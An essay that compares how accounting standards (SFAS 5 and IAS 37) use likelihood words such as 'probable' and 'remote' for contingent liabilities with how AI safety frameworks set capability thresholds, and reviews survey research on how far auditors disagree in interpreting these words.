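# Likelihood words in accounting rules and AI safety frameworks: what research on contingent liabilities implies for capability thresholds

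## How do accountants and AI developers turn uncertainty into a decision?

A contingent liability is a possible loss or obligation whose existence or size depends on an uncertain future event. For example, a company being sued does not know whether it owes anything until a court rules or the parties settle. It must still publish accounts in the meantime, and accounting standards tell it how to treat the uncertainty using likelihood words, which are words or phrases that stand for a probability. If the company thinks a loss is "probable", it normally records the loss in the accounts themselves, which accountants call recognition or accrual. If it thinks the loss is possible but not probable, it describes the loss in the notes to the accounts, which is called disclosure. If the chance is "remote", it may leave the matter out.

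Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision. Before they release a model, they judge whether it could, for instance, give "significant" help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If they conclude that it could, their published policies call for stronger safeguards. Like accounting rules, those policies rely largely on ordinary words. Accountants have worked with such words for half a century, and researchers have measured how much trained people differ in interpreting them. But the accounting research developed separately from the writing on AI policy, so most of its implications for AI policy are drawn by analogy.

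### The US rule

In March 1975 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards, issued Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 5, or SFAS 5. The FASB later moved the text into a single rulebook, and accountants now cite it as ASC 450-20. According to the accounting firm Deloitte's guide *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* (2025), the guidance has not changed significantly for decades.

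US standards use the term "loss contingency" for an existing situation that may turn out to have cost the company something, depending on what happens next. The definitions of the likelihood words are short. In the PCAOB's *Exhibit I—Excerpts from Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 5*, an extract that the US audit regulator keeps among its auditing standards, they read as follows:

- "Probable" means that the future event is "likely to occur".
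- "Reasonably possible" means that the chance is "more than remote but less than likely".
- "Remote" means that the chance is "slight".

Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that these definitions have no quantitative thresholds and that companies have to exercise judgment. The definitions are also close to circular, because the FASB explained "probable" with a near-synonym and defined the middle category only as falling between the other two.

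Likelihood is one of two tests for accrual. The information available before the company issues its accounts must indicate that a liability had probably arisen, or an asset had probably lost value, by the closing date of those accounts. The company must also be able to make a reasonable estimate of the amount. When a loss fails either test, the company does not accrue it, but it must still disclose the loss if there is at least a reasonable possibility that one has occurred. The note has to describe the matter and give an estimate of the possible loss or its range, or else state that the company cannot make one. Holmes, Phelan and Thesing (2004), in *When to Set a Reserve*, guidance for company lawyers, set out the combinations like this:

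| Likelihood of loss | Can the company reasonably estimate it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Yes | Accrue |
| Probable | No | Disclose |
| Reasonably possible | Yes or no | Disclose |
| Remote | Does not matter | None |

A single dispute can fall into two rows. In an FASB example, a company is in court over its income tax. Recent decisions make it probable that the company will owe $2 million on one part of the case. Another part is open to interpretation and could add $8 million. The company accrues the $2 million if that is a reasonable estimate, and discloses the additional $8 million if there is a reasonable possibility of having to pay it.

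Under a 1976 FASB interpretation, a company that faces a probable loss within a range accrues the low end and discloses the rest if no figure in the range is a better estimate than any other. This can produce odd results. Holmes and colleagues describe a defendant with a 75% chance of losing a case that could cost anything from zero to $1 million. The low end is zero, so the company accrues nothing for a loss it considers probable, and readers learn of the case only from the notes.

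A company can also stay silent about claims that nobody has yet made. Suppose it suspects that it has infringed a patent, and the patent's owner shows no sign of noticing. The company first judges whether a claim is probable. If it thinks not, it neither accrues nor discloses anything, no matter how badly it would fare in court.

### The international rule

Companies in many other countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its rule for uncertain losses, *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), has been in force since July 1999. The IASB calls an uncertain liability a "provision" if the company records it in the accounts and a "contingent liability" if it does not. The wider meaning of "contingent liability", which covers both, is more useful for comparing the two systems.

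A company recognises a provision when it has a present obligation from a past event, when it is probable that the company will have to give up resources to settle the obligation, and when the company can reliably estimate the amount. An event is "probable" if it is "more likely than not to occur", meaning that its chance is above 50%. A company that does not recognise the loss discloses it unless the possibility of paying is "remote", a word that the IASB left undefined.

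Even the definition of "probable" has a footnote saying that it does not necessarily apply in the IASB's other standards, so an accountant who finds the word in one of those may have to work out its meaning again.

The estimate test is also easier to meet than its US counterpart. The IASB holds that, "except in extremely rare cases", a company can work out a range of outcomes and so make a sufficiently reliable estimate.

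The IASB requires much more certainty for possible gains. A company suing someone may record its expected winnings only once they are "virtually certain", and it discloses them when they are merely probable. The stated reason is that the company might otherwise report income that never arrives. A 60% chance is therefore enough to record a loss but not a gain, and the difference comes from a view about which mistake is worse.

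The IASB is partway through amending IAS 37. Its draft, *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2024), would clarify how a company decides whether it has a present obligation, which costs it should count, and what rate it should use to discount future payments. According to the IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2024), the amendments would not change the likelihood test, which requires an outflow to be probable, or the requirement for a reliable estimate.

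Most of the trouble since then has been about levies, such as bank levies and property taxes. The IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026), a staff paper from June, shows tentative decisions on all the main points that respondents had raised. The board still had to review costs and benefits and decide whether to consult again. On 18 November 2026 it was still working on levies and the transition to the new rules, and the IASB (2026) again reported only tentative decisions from that meeting. None of the changes under discussion would alter the meaning of "probable".

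### Who makes the judgement

Preparers, the company staff who draw up the financial statements, make the first judgement. Under IAS 37, management estimates the outcome, drawing on experience of similar cases and sometimes on reports from independent experts. The FASB lists more factors to consider in a lawsuit, including the nature and progress of the case, the views of lawyers, the record of this company and others in similar disputes, and whether management intends to fight or settle. Auditors then check the result and question the company's lawyers themselves.

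Outside lawyers answer auditors under an American Bar Association policy, and Holmes and colleagues report that they frequently say little more than that the case is continuing and the outcome is difficult to predict. The company's in-house lawyers therefore have to assess the likelihood of a loss. They typically think in percentages, but the finance department needs one of the FASB's words, so someone has to convert the percentages into those words.

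A lawyer may see an offer to settle as a tactic unrelated to the merits of the case, while an accountant tends to take it as a sign that the company expects to lose. Holmes and colleagues advise that a company should treat its own offer as the low end of a probable loss unless it has compelling reasons not to.

Early in a case, a lawyer often cannot judge the odds. The FASB said that a lawyer's inability to predict a win does not by itself make a loss probable, so the company accrues nothing. But a company that cannot assess the chance of a loss cannot call it remote either. Holmes and colleagues think most practitioners would treat such a loss as reasonably possible and disclose it.

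The US definitions contain no number, so companies may set their own percentage above which a risk counts as probable. Holmes and colleagues recommend a written policy and, above all, consistency. They warn against accruing at 65% in a good year and then waiting for 80% in a tough quarter. That warning comes from practitioners' experience, not measurement, but it shows that they thought the wording left room for such a shift. Under IAS 37, companies reassess their contingent liabilities continually, and a case that becomes probable goes into the accounts for the period in which the odds changed.

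### One lawsuit under both rules

Suppose a former customer sues a manufacturer for $10 million over goods delivered last year. The manufacturer intends to fight, and its lawyers put the chance of losing at 60%. It will pay the full $10 million if it loses and nothing if it wins.

Under IAS 37, the manufacturer recognises a provision because, at 60%, it is more likely than not to have an obligation that it will have to pay. For a single obligation, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate, and here that is $10 million. The IASB also tells companies to consider the other possible outcomes, and the only other outcome here is lower. It also describes the best estimate as what the company would rationally pay to be rid of the obligation, which for a company indifferent to risk would be about $6 million (60% of $10 million). Someone could therefore argue for less than the full sum, but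 $10 million is the straightforward answer.

Under the US rule the arithmetic of the claim is the same and the likelihood question is hard. Is a 60% chance "likely"? O'Reilly's *IFRS and US GAAP, with Website*, a comparison of the two systems, places the international line at just over 50% and describes the US one as generally higher, without fixing it. Holmes and colleagues considered a 65% chance of loss and concluded that some people would accrue it while others would call it only reasonably possible. At 60% the case for accrual is weaker still. (How far accountants differ when researchers ask them for numbers is a matter of measurement, taken up in the next section.) So the $10 million lawsuit has at least these outcomes:

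| Rule and reading | Recorded in the accounts | In the notes |
|---|---|---|
| IAS 37 | $10 million | Description of the provision and its uncertainties |
| US rule, 60% read as "probable" | $10 million | Nature of the accrual, where needed to avoid misleading readers |
| US rule, 60% read as "reasonably possible" | Nothing | Description of the lawsuit and a possible loss of up to $10 million |

The lawyers' estimate is the same in every row, but the manufacturer's reported profit before tax is $10 million lower in the first two rows than in the third. No cash has moved in any row, because an accrual doesn't set money aside.

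The gap is so large because the likelihood word determines whether the company reserves the whole loss or nothing. Holmes and colleagues quiz their readers on a version of this. If a company will contest a case and has a 30% chance of losing $1 million, the reserve is zero, not $300,000. If the chance is 75%, the reserve is $1 million, not $750,000. Near the threshold, a small change in the estimated probability, or in someone's sense of what "probable" means, can switch the reserve between zero and the full amount.

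Some accounting methods don't use a likelihood threshold. Under IAS 37, a company with a large number of similar obligations weights each possible outcome by its probability. In the IASB's example, a manufacturer expects 75% of its products to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one. The provision is 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000. Fair-value accounting, which prices a liability as a market would, also assigns a value to losses that are less than probable. The US contingency rule applies neither method to a single lawsuit, so whether a company records a loss depends largely on whether it judges the loss "probable".

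US and international rules can produce different figures even when both require a company to record a loss. In a variation on the example, the manufacturer is almost certain to lose, and the damages could be anything from $4 million to $10 million, with no figure more likely than another. According to a comparison by the accounting firm PwC, the US rule calls for the low end of such a range and the international rule for the midpoint, so the manufacturer would record $4 million under the US rule and $7 million under the international one.

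### How an AI developer decides

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on when a model's dangerous capabilities require more safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have issued them. The frameworks cover a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

In an AI safety framework, a capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or do further analysis. Many thresholds concern uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using the model compared with a stated baseline without it. The baseline matters a good deal because help that seems large compared with working from memory may add little for someone who already has a search engine and a textbook.

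A determination is the developer's formal judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A risk rating describes how much overall risk remains once the safeguards are in place, usually in a phrase such as "low" or "very low".

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model can "significantly" help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. To test this, the developer gives volunteers with that training a planning exercise with the dangerous details removed. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. The internet-only group gets 20% of the steps right on average and the group with the model gets 35%, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points.

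That figure does not settle whether the result is significant, because the framework sets no threshold in points. Staff weigh the result alongside other evidence, such as the opinion of biologists who have questioned the model at length, and a senior executive signs the determination. If the result is judged significant, the developer must block more requests, guard the model's files more closely against theft, and perhaps delay the release. Otherwise, it releases the model on the usual terms. After adding the safeguards, the developer may rate the remaining risk "low" without contradiction, because the determination was about what the model can do and the rating is about what is likely to happen once the model is restricted.

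### What the two decisions have in common

The manufacturer with the lawsuit and the developer with the model make much the same kind of decision. In each case, the threshold is a word that no number fully defines, and people inside the organisation weigh the evidence and decide whether the case meets it. If they decide that it does, their own employer must take a charge against profit in one case, and add safeguards or delay a release in the other. People who agree on the measurement can still reach different decisions. Preparers may accept the lawyers' 60% estimate but differ over whether it is "probable", just as the developer's staff may accept the 15 points but differ over whether they are "significant".

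However, "probable" is a likelihood word, while "significantly" describes the size of an effect. AI decisions can also involve likelihood words, because a test on a few dozen volunteers leaves doubt about the true uplift. A developer may end up saying that a model is "unlikely" to have crossed a threshold that is itself defined by the word "significantly", and its staff then have to interpret both words.

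Accountants and AI developers also judge different things. The accountant judges a future event, the ruling or settlement that will show whether the company has lost money, while the developer usually judges whether the model already has an ability on the day of the test. The two overlap somewhat, because both accounting rules formally require accountants to judge whether an obligation existed at the end of the year. But the accountant expects a later event to supply the answer, while the developer has to infer the ability from tests and experts' interpretations of the results.

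## What probabilities do readers attach to the same words?

The manufacturer's lawyers put its chance of losing at 60%, and its accountants have to decide whether that is "probable". Accounting researchers have studied such decisions mostly by giving professionals a list of likelihood words and asking for a percentage for each. Some researchers ask for the percentage that best matches a word, some for the range it covers, and some for the lowest percentage at which it applies. That lowest percentage, the reader's cut-off, matters most for the accounts because it determines whether a loss counts as "probable".

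Auditors and managers may differ in the average probability they attach to a word, and members of each group may also differ among themselves. These two kinds of difference are easy to confuse. Suppose half the auditors in a survey read "probable" as 55% and half as 85%, and the managers split the same way. Both groups average 70%, but two auditors picked at random have about an even chance of being 30 points apart.

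### Where group averages agree

Reimers (1992), in *Additional Evidence on the Need for Disclosure Reform*, asked auditors, engineering managers, marketing managers and business school students to give percentages for 30 common expressions of uncertainty. The groups agreed within what Reimers considered a reasonable range on the three terms in SFAS 5 ("remote", "reasonably possible" and "probable"). *Uncertainty Expressions in Accounting*, by Zhang, De Zoysa and Cortese, collects figures from her study and others, and shows that the groups were also close on "possible" by itself. The auditors averaged 52.0%, the engineering managers 48.9%, the marketing managers 49.9% and the students 52.6%. In a British survey from 2002, financial directors put "possible" at 41% and auditors put it at 42%.

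Aharony and Dotan (2004), in *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations*, added financial analysts, who use company accounts, to the comparison. Company managers and external auditors gave very similar numbers for both "remote" and "probable", while analysts were on average more conservative about both words. For "remote", audit partners' numbers fell between those of company managers and analysts, while audit managers, who rank below partners, were closer to company managers. Aharony and Dotan warn that companies may omit information investors would value about possible losses. An audit may not correct this, because the auditor and the company can agree that a loss is remote when an analyst would not.

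People who write accounting rules can also interpret these words differently from those who apply them. On average, New Zealand's standard setters put "possible" at 33.5% and its accountants put it at 48.9%, according to figures Zhang and colleagues take from a 1999 comparison by Laswad and Mak. In *Interpretations of Probability Expressions*, Laswad and Mak found that the two groups still ranked the phrases in a similar order. A standard setter could therefore correctly expect accountants to treat "possible" as weaker than "probable" but misjudge the probability they attach to it by about 15 percentage points.

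### "Probable" across countries

US accountants tend to put "probable" a little above 70%. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter found that certified public accountants (CPAs) put "probable" at 71.4% on average and "likely" at 70.9%. They also cite a review of seven earlier studies with averages for "probable" between 70% and 77%. The near-identical averages for the two words fit the FASB's definition of "probable" as "likely".

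The IASB's definition matches auditors' interpretations less well. IAS 37 treats "probable" and "more likely than not" as the same thing. For *Auditors interpretations of 'in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, Shying asked 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, around 2000, for the minimum percentage they attached to each of 20 expressions. All were managers or above at one of the five largest accounting firms, and about nine in ten had applied standards that contain such words. The average minimum was 62.6% for "probable" and 55.9% for "more likely than not", a statistically significant difference. An auditor who applied the 62.6% threshold would leave out some losses that IAS 37 requires a company to record.

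Shying found a statistically significant difference between the three places for only one expression, "virtually certain". Its average was 82.3% in Hong Kong, 90.4% in Singapore and 93.4% in Malaysia. Since "virtually certain" is the IASB's test for recording a possible gain, auditors in Hong Kong would in principle let companies record gains sooner. But this is weak evidence of a national difference, because 20 tests at the usual 5% level should produce about one positive result by chance even if there were no real differences. And with 20 or fewer auditors in each place, Shying could easily have missed moderate differences in the other expressions.

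In a later, much larger survey, staff of the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) and the Korea Accounting Standards Board (KASB) asked about 14 terms from the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the set of IASB standards that includes IAS 37. *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (AASB and KASB, 2015) reports preliminary results based on 661 responses, from 77 auditors and 120 preparers in Australia and 324 auditors and 140 preparers in Korea. Each person gave a lower and an upper percentage for every term, and the staff compared the midpoints.

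For "probable", Australian auditors averaged 73.3% and Australian preparers 71.9%, while Korean auditors averaged 78.0% and Korean preparers 78.1%. Auditors and preparers in the same country differed by less than two points, and the two countries differed by about five or six. These figures are preliminary, but IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016) reports that the two boards' final report of 2016 reached consistent findings. Disclosure Hub's *Eye of the beholder* (2016) quotes the boards' announcement that accountants in the two countries interpreted certain terms differently, with Koreans setting a higher threshold for "probable".

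Most of the gap between Shying's 62.6% and the Australian 73.3% probably comes from a difference in the questions asked. Shying's auditors gave a minimum, while the Australian figure is a typical value for "probable". The Australian auditors' range for the word ran on average from 60.2% to 86.5%, and its lower end is close to Shying's figure. The US figure of about 71% is also a typical value, so US accountants may well start recording losses at a lower probability.

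### The gap below "reasonably possible"

Under the FASB's definitions, "reasonably possible" begins where "remote" ends. Reimers's auditors put "remote" at 9.4% on average, and the CPAs whom Doupnik and Richter surveyed put it at 16.4%, so a loss with a 30% chance ought to count as reasonably possible and be disclosed by the company.

Most readers going by ordinary meaning would not call a 30% chance "reasonably possible". The auditors in Shying's study gave an average minimum for the phrase of 57.6% in Hong Kong, 55.4% in Malaysia and 64.8% in Singapore. The Singapore auditors' minimum for "probable" was lower, at 62.0%. The auditors worked under standards based on the IASB's and did not have to follow the FASB's definition, so they were not misapplying a rule. But according to Doupnik and Richter, Reimers found a similar gap in the US terms, with none of SFAS 5's three expressions covering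 a range of uncertainty between "remote" and "reasonably possible".

They also describe a 1989 study in which Davidson found similar results among practising accountants and accounting students. Davidson thought "reasonably possible" was too close to "probable" and suggested replacing it with a word such as "sometimes", which readers would place nearer the middle. While the phrase remains in use, an accountant facing a loss she considers 30% likely has to apply its definition instead of its ordinary meaning. If she forgets, she may think "remote" fits best, and the company may not disclose the loss.

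### How far individuals differ

Individual answers vary widely around the averages in the previous sections. The table gives each group's average, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Readers | Question | "Probable" | "Remote" |
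|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong auditors | Minimum | 62.4% (15.2) | 8.6% (7.4) |
| Malaysian auditors | Minimum | 63.4% (14.0) | 9.1% (12.5) |
| Singapore auditors | Minimum | 62.0% (11.2) | 12.5% (10.5) |
| Australian auditors | Range | 73.3% (13.6) | 7.8% (12.6) |
| Australian preparers | Range | 71.9% (11.5) | 7.6% (10.0) |
| Korean auditors | Range | 78.0% (11.3) | 9.1% (7.7) |
| Korean preparers | Range | 78.1% (13.0) | 10.3% (11.7) |

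The first three rows are from Shying, and the rest are from the preliminary AASB and KASB results. In Shying's sample, the three averages for "probable" are within 1.5 points of each other, while the standard deviations are 11 to 15 points. Two auditors in Hong Kong are therefore likely to differ far more from each other than the average Hong Kong auditor differs from the average Malaysian one.

Even where the averages differ, they are a weak guide to any one auditor's answer. The 4.7-point gap between Korean and Australian auditors is well under half of either group's standard deviation. If both sets of answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Korean auditor would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen Australian one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ.

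Readers disagree much more about some expressions than others. Among the CPAs whom Doupnik and Richter surveyed, the standard deviation ranged from 9.7 points for "reasonable assurance" to 23.5 for "no longer probable", and it was generally larger for expressions that they put below 50%. The Australian auditors' answers for "highly unlikely" averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so some must have put it far above 15%. 杜 and 王 (2005), in *機率詞彙與審計判斷* ("Probability Expressions and Audit Judgment"), tested 196 auditors from 14 firms in Taiwan on 39 expressions. The standard deviation was never below 12.9 points, and it reached 29.6 for "significant doubt".

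They also calculated Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank a set of items, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). On a selection of expressions that they could compare with Reimers's study, her participants scored 0.879 and the Taiwanese auditors 0.501. W reflects only the order of the expressions, so people can score high and still disagree about the probabilities. If one auditor puts "remote", "possible" and "probable" at 5%, 30% and 55% and another puts them at 15%, 50% and 85%, their W is 1.

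People also underestimate how much their readings differ. In *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases*, Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) asked 49 audit managers how they interpreted 17 phrases from audit practice and six variations on them. Their readings varied substantially. For "possible", for instance, Zhang and colleagues record an average of 49.6% and a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points. Most of the managers underestimated this variation. The ranges they gave to cover 90% of other auditors' answers covered only 56% on average.

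An auditor who assumes that everyone shares her reading of "probable" has no reason to ask a colleague what he means by it. Amer and colleagues make this point, and they used their results to look for phrases that do better on both counts. Their proposed scale has five steps: "remote", "low", "as likely as not", "more likely than not" and "highly probable". It includes only one of the FASB's three terms, "remote".

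These samples are old and mostly small. Their age may matter less than it would in a survey of accounting practice, because the FASB has not changed its definitions since 1975 and the 2015 results show a similar spread. Their small size is a bigger problem for estimating exact figures for a particular group. Still, the standard deviations for "probable" were similar among Shying's 55 auditors and in the 661 Australian and Korean responses, at roughly 11 to 15 points.

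### How often two readers would disagree

It is possible to estimate what this spread does to a decision. Suppose that readers' cut-offs for "probable" follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A reader records a loss of probability *p* if her cut-off is at or below *p*. The share of readers who record it is then about

Φ((*p* − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

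Shying's figures suit the calculation because his auditors gave minimum probabilities, which are cut-offs. Across all 55 auditors, *m* is 62.56% and *s* is 13.23 points. For the manufacturer's lawsuit, with *p* at 60%, the value in the brackets is (60 − 62.56)/13.23, or −0.19, and Φ(−0.19) is 0.42. So about 42% of such readers would record the $10 million loss.

If *q* is the share of readers who would record the loss, the chance that two readers chosen at random disagree about recording it is 2*q*(1 − *q*). For this lawsuit, that is 2 × 0.42 × 0.58, or about 49%, close to the maximum of 50%. A second reader would therefore agree with the first about as often as a coin toss would.

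The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column shows the result if readers applied their cut-offs for "more likely than not". Shying found that these cut-offs had a mean of 55.91% and a standard deviation of 8.45 points.

| Chance of loss | Share who would record it as "probable" | Chance that two readers disagree on "probable" | Chance that two readers disagree on "more likely than not" |
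|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 50% | 17% | 28% | 37% |
| 60% | 42% | 49% | 43% |
| 70% | 71% | 41% | 9% |
| 80% | 91% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 98% | 4% | Under 1% |

Readers disagree about whether a loss is "probable" mainly when its chance is between about 50% and 80%. "More likely than not" narrows that range, so two readers would rarely disagree about a loss with a 70% chance. But the phrase does not reduce disagreement about losses close to the 50% cut-off, and at exactly 50% it makes disagreement somewhat more common than "probable" does.

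The average gap between two readers' cut-offs is 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13 times the standard deviation. For "probable" it is 15 percentage points. If a company's cases were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two readers would therefore classify about 15% of them differently. Real cases are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and readers would disagree often about closely fought lawsuits but almost never about hopeless claims.

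Sampling error probably doesn't change the result for the manufacturer much. Shying sampled 55 auditors, so the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 66%. Across that range, the share who record the loss would vary from roughly a third to a half, but the chance that two auditors disagree would stay between 44% and 50%.

Applying his figures to a US company requires a bigger assumption. Given the IASB's 50% line, the 58% who left out the lawsuit would have been using their own sense of the word instead of the official definition. US accountants have no such line, but their own sense of the word may be different. Suppose, for illustration, that their cut-offs average 71.4%, the typical value that Doupnik and Richter found for "probable", with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, the average in that study for expressions above 50%. Only about 20% of readers would then record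 the $10 million, and two readers would disagree about a third of the time. This assumption probably overstates the US cut-off, because it treats people's typical value for the word as the lowest value they would accept.

The formula also assumes that everyone accepts the 60%. In a real lawsuit, people may also disagree about the odds, which would add to the disagreement. Colleagues can also discuss a case or follow a firm-wide rule on what counts as "probable", which would reduce it. 杜 and 王 tested whether auditors in firms with more structured procedures interpret the words more similarly. Only two of their 39 correlations were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

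### Words in context and actual decisions

Many of these participants saw the words in a list, without the context accountants have at work. Shying acknowledges that his results might not hold for words in context. Context could increase the variation between readers, as Doupnik and Richter report it did in psychology research.

After asking about the words in a list, the Australian and Korean staff showed people 17 excerpts from 12 standards and asked for percentages again. In the IAS 37 passage on recording a liability, the average for "probable" was 62.0% in Australia and 70.9% in Korea. Both figures are lower than on the list, so the context brought readers nearer to the official definition. But the gap between the countries grew to almost nine points.

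The difference was larger for "remote". In the passage on disclosing a liability, Australians put it at 11.3% and Koreans at 26.8%. A Korean company could therefore leave out a lawsuit with a 20% chance of loss that an Australian company would describe in its notes under the same standard. Korean translators used two expressions for "remote", and in a passage on assets that contained the other expression, Australians put it at 9.1% and Koreans at 9.9%.

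In *The Problems of Consistent IFRS Interpretation*, Koleśnik (2025) gave Polish and British accountants and auditors identical excerpts from the standards and asked for the threshold at which they would recognise an item. This task is closer to the judgement a preparer makes than assigning percentages to a list of words.

The percentage an auditor gives for a word in a questionnaire may still be a poor guide to what that auditor does with a client's accounts. 杜 and 王 also asked their auditors how much a client should set aside for customers who might not pay. Some read that a major customer's failure to pay was "probable", and others that it was "remote". The word affected the amount, but among auditors who read the same word, the percentage they attached to it had no significant correlation with the amount they chose. 杜 and 王 suggest that auditors may not apply their abstract reading of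 a word to a specific case, or that those who read it alike may still differ over how large a provision it calls for. The auditors judged how much to set aside, not whether to record a loss at all, so the task does not directly test the disagreement rates above. But it is a reason to treat those rates as estimates of how differently people read "probable", which may not match how often their final accounts would differ.

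## Why do trained readers disagree?

The auditors who answered these questionnaires had nothing to gain by putting "probable" at 55% or 85%, so self-serving interpretation, covered in the next section, cannot explain their disagreement. Experiments in accounting and psychology suggest that readers' interpretations depend on how common the event is, how bad it would be, which language they are using, and whether the phrase emphasizes the chance that the event will happen or the chance that it won't. None of these experiments involved AI developers, so their implications for AI frameworks are predictions.

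### How common the event is

The FASB intended "probable" to mean the same thing for every kind of loss. To test whether it does, Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, asked audit managers to interpret the FASB's terms for kinds of events that happen more or less often. The managers read "probable" as a higher probability for the kinds of events that happen more often.

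Psychologists had already found this effect outside accounting. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, showed professional weather forecasters statements about medical situations. They also gave students matched forecasts that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the events to be. Base rates strongly affected how people read neutral words such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually". Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives an example from this research in which people thought "likely" meant a higher chance of rain in London than in Cairo. Their answers were a weighted average of the word's own meaning and the base rate.

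Suppose that "probable" by itself means 70% to an auditor, and that she gives this figure four times as much weight as the base rate. If companies lose 60% of disputes of a certain kind, she reads "probable" as 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60%, or 68%. If they lose only 10%, she reads it as 58%. If she used these figures as her cut-offs, she would require a higher chance of loss before recording the more common kind of loss. She would record the manufacturer's lawsuit, with its 60% chance of loss, if companies lose 10% of such cases, but not if they lose 60%.

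Base rates may have the opposite effect when people start from a number and look for a word. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment in which Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People who believed the traveller was going to Calcutta tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who believed the destination was Honolulu tended towards phrases that imply a lower chance, such as "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also later remembered the number as higher. If accountants behaved the same way, they would see a 60% chance of loss as more certain in a common kind of dispute and would be quicker to record the loss.

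*Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5* (Du and Stevens, 2011) found neither effect on the choice of words. Accounting students chose a phrase for each of 11 numerical probabilities in each of two default conditions. The base rate affected how they assessed the uncertainty, but not which phrase they matched to a number. The students were also fairly consistent with one another, and Du and Stevens suggest that auditors should start with a numerical probability and then choose the phrase. The students were choosing among the terms of an accounting standard, which may be why context did not affect their choices, although it did in the malaria experiment. Experienced auditors may not behave like students.

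The manufacturer's accountants start with the lawyers' 60%, so their task resembles the one in Du and Stevens's experiment. An investor who reads in the notes that a loss is "reasonably possible" has to turn that phrase into a number, and Amer and colleagues found that base rates matter in that step.

There are too few past cases of catastrophic AI misuse to give a useful base rate, so readers of an AI framework would probably each supply their own. One staff member might think of the earlier models that stayed below a threshold and start near zero, while a colleague might think of how fast models are improving and start much higher. They could then read "likely" in the same expert's report as different probabilities. This is less certain for "unlikely", because Wallsten and colleagues found strong effects for neutral words and words for higher probabilities.

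### How bad the outcome is

The likelihood tests in the US and international accounting rules do not depend on the size of the possible loss. But the severity of an outcome can affect how people read a likelihood word. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people what probability a doctor meant by a phrase such as "slight chance" when talking about conditions that included warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer.

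At first, people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. But serious conditions also tend to be rarer, so the base rates could have hidden an effect of severity. Weber reports that people who thought they were equally prone to stomach trouble and skin cancer read "slight chance" as a higher probability for cancer. Patt and Schrag report that when the researchers told people the base rates were the same, the numbers rose with severity up to a point, then fell as the conditions became life-threatening. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained.

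In a later experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people took a doctor's "possible" to mean a significantly higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. This is better evidence that severity affects interpretation, because insomnia is far more common and base rates alone should have led people to give it the higher probability.

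Weber attributes the effect to the harm from being wrong. Someone who underestimates a slight chance of cancer may miss treatment that would have saved her life, while someone who overestimates it may only have unnecessary check-ups, so people lean towards the higher number. If Weber is right, the effect should disappear when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and people should lean towards the lower number when overestimating is worse.

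Patt and Schrag found the opposite of a severity effect among readers, who interpreted the same phrase as a lower probability when it described a more severe event. The researchers asked each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four questions about the weather in early September. Half the students played a television forecaster and chose a phrase for a 10% chance of either a hurricane near Boston or light snow. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose a range of probabilities. The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow. The viewers' most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

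Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the chance of serious events and that listeners expect this and correct for it. They worried about scientific reports that assign each word a fixed range of probabilities, whatever the event. Writers of such reports no longer exaggerate, but readers may keep correcting for exaggeration and so underestimate the worst risks. However, the viewers' answers don't isolate the effect of severity. A student who thought hurricanes were rarer in Boston than September snow would have given the hurricane a lower number for that reason alone.

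These experiments predict that people will read "unlikely" differently depending on the danger, so in an AI framework it could mean one probability for a biological attack and another for a cyberattack. They do not predict whether people will read it as too high or too low a probability, because the catastrophes these frameworks cover are both very severe and very rare. Weber's explanation also predicts that colleagues will disagree. A biosecurity specialist who worries most about missing a dangerous model would read "unlikely" as a higher probability than a product manager who worries most about a needless delay. These predictions rest on studies of medical conditions and weather, not of accountants judging losses.

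### Language and culture

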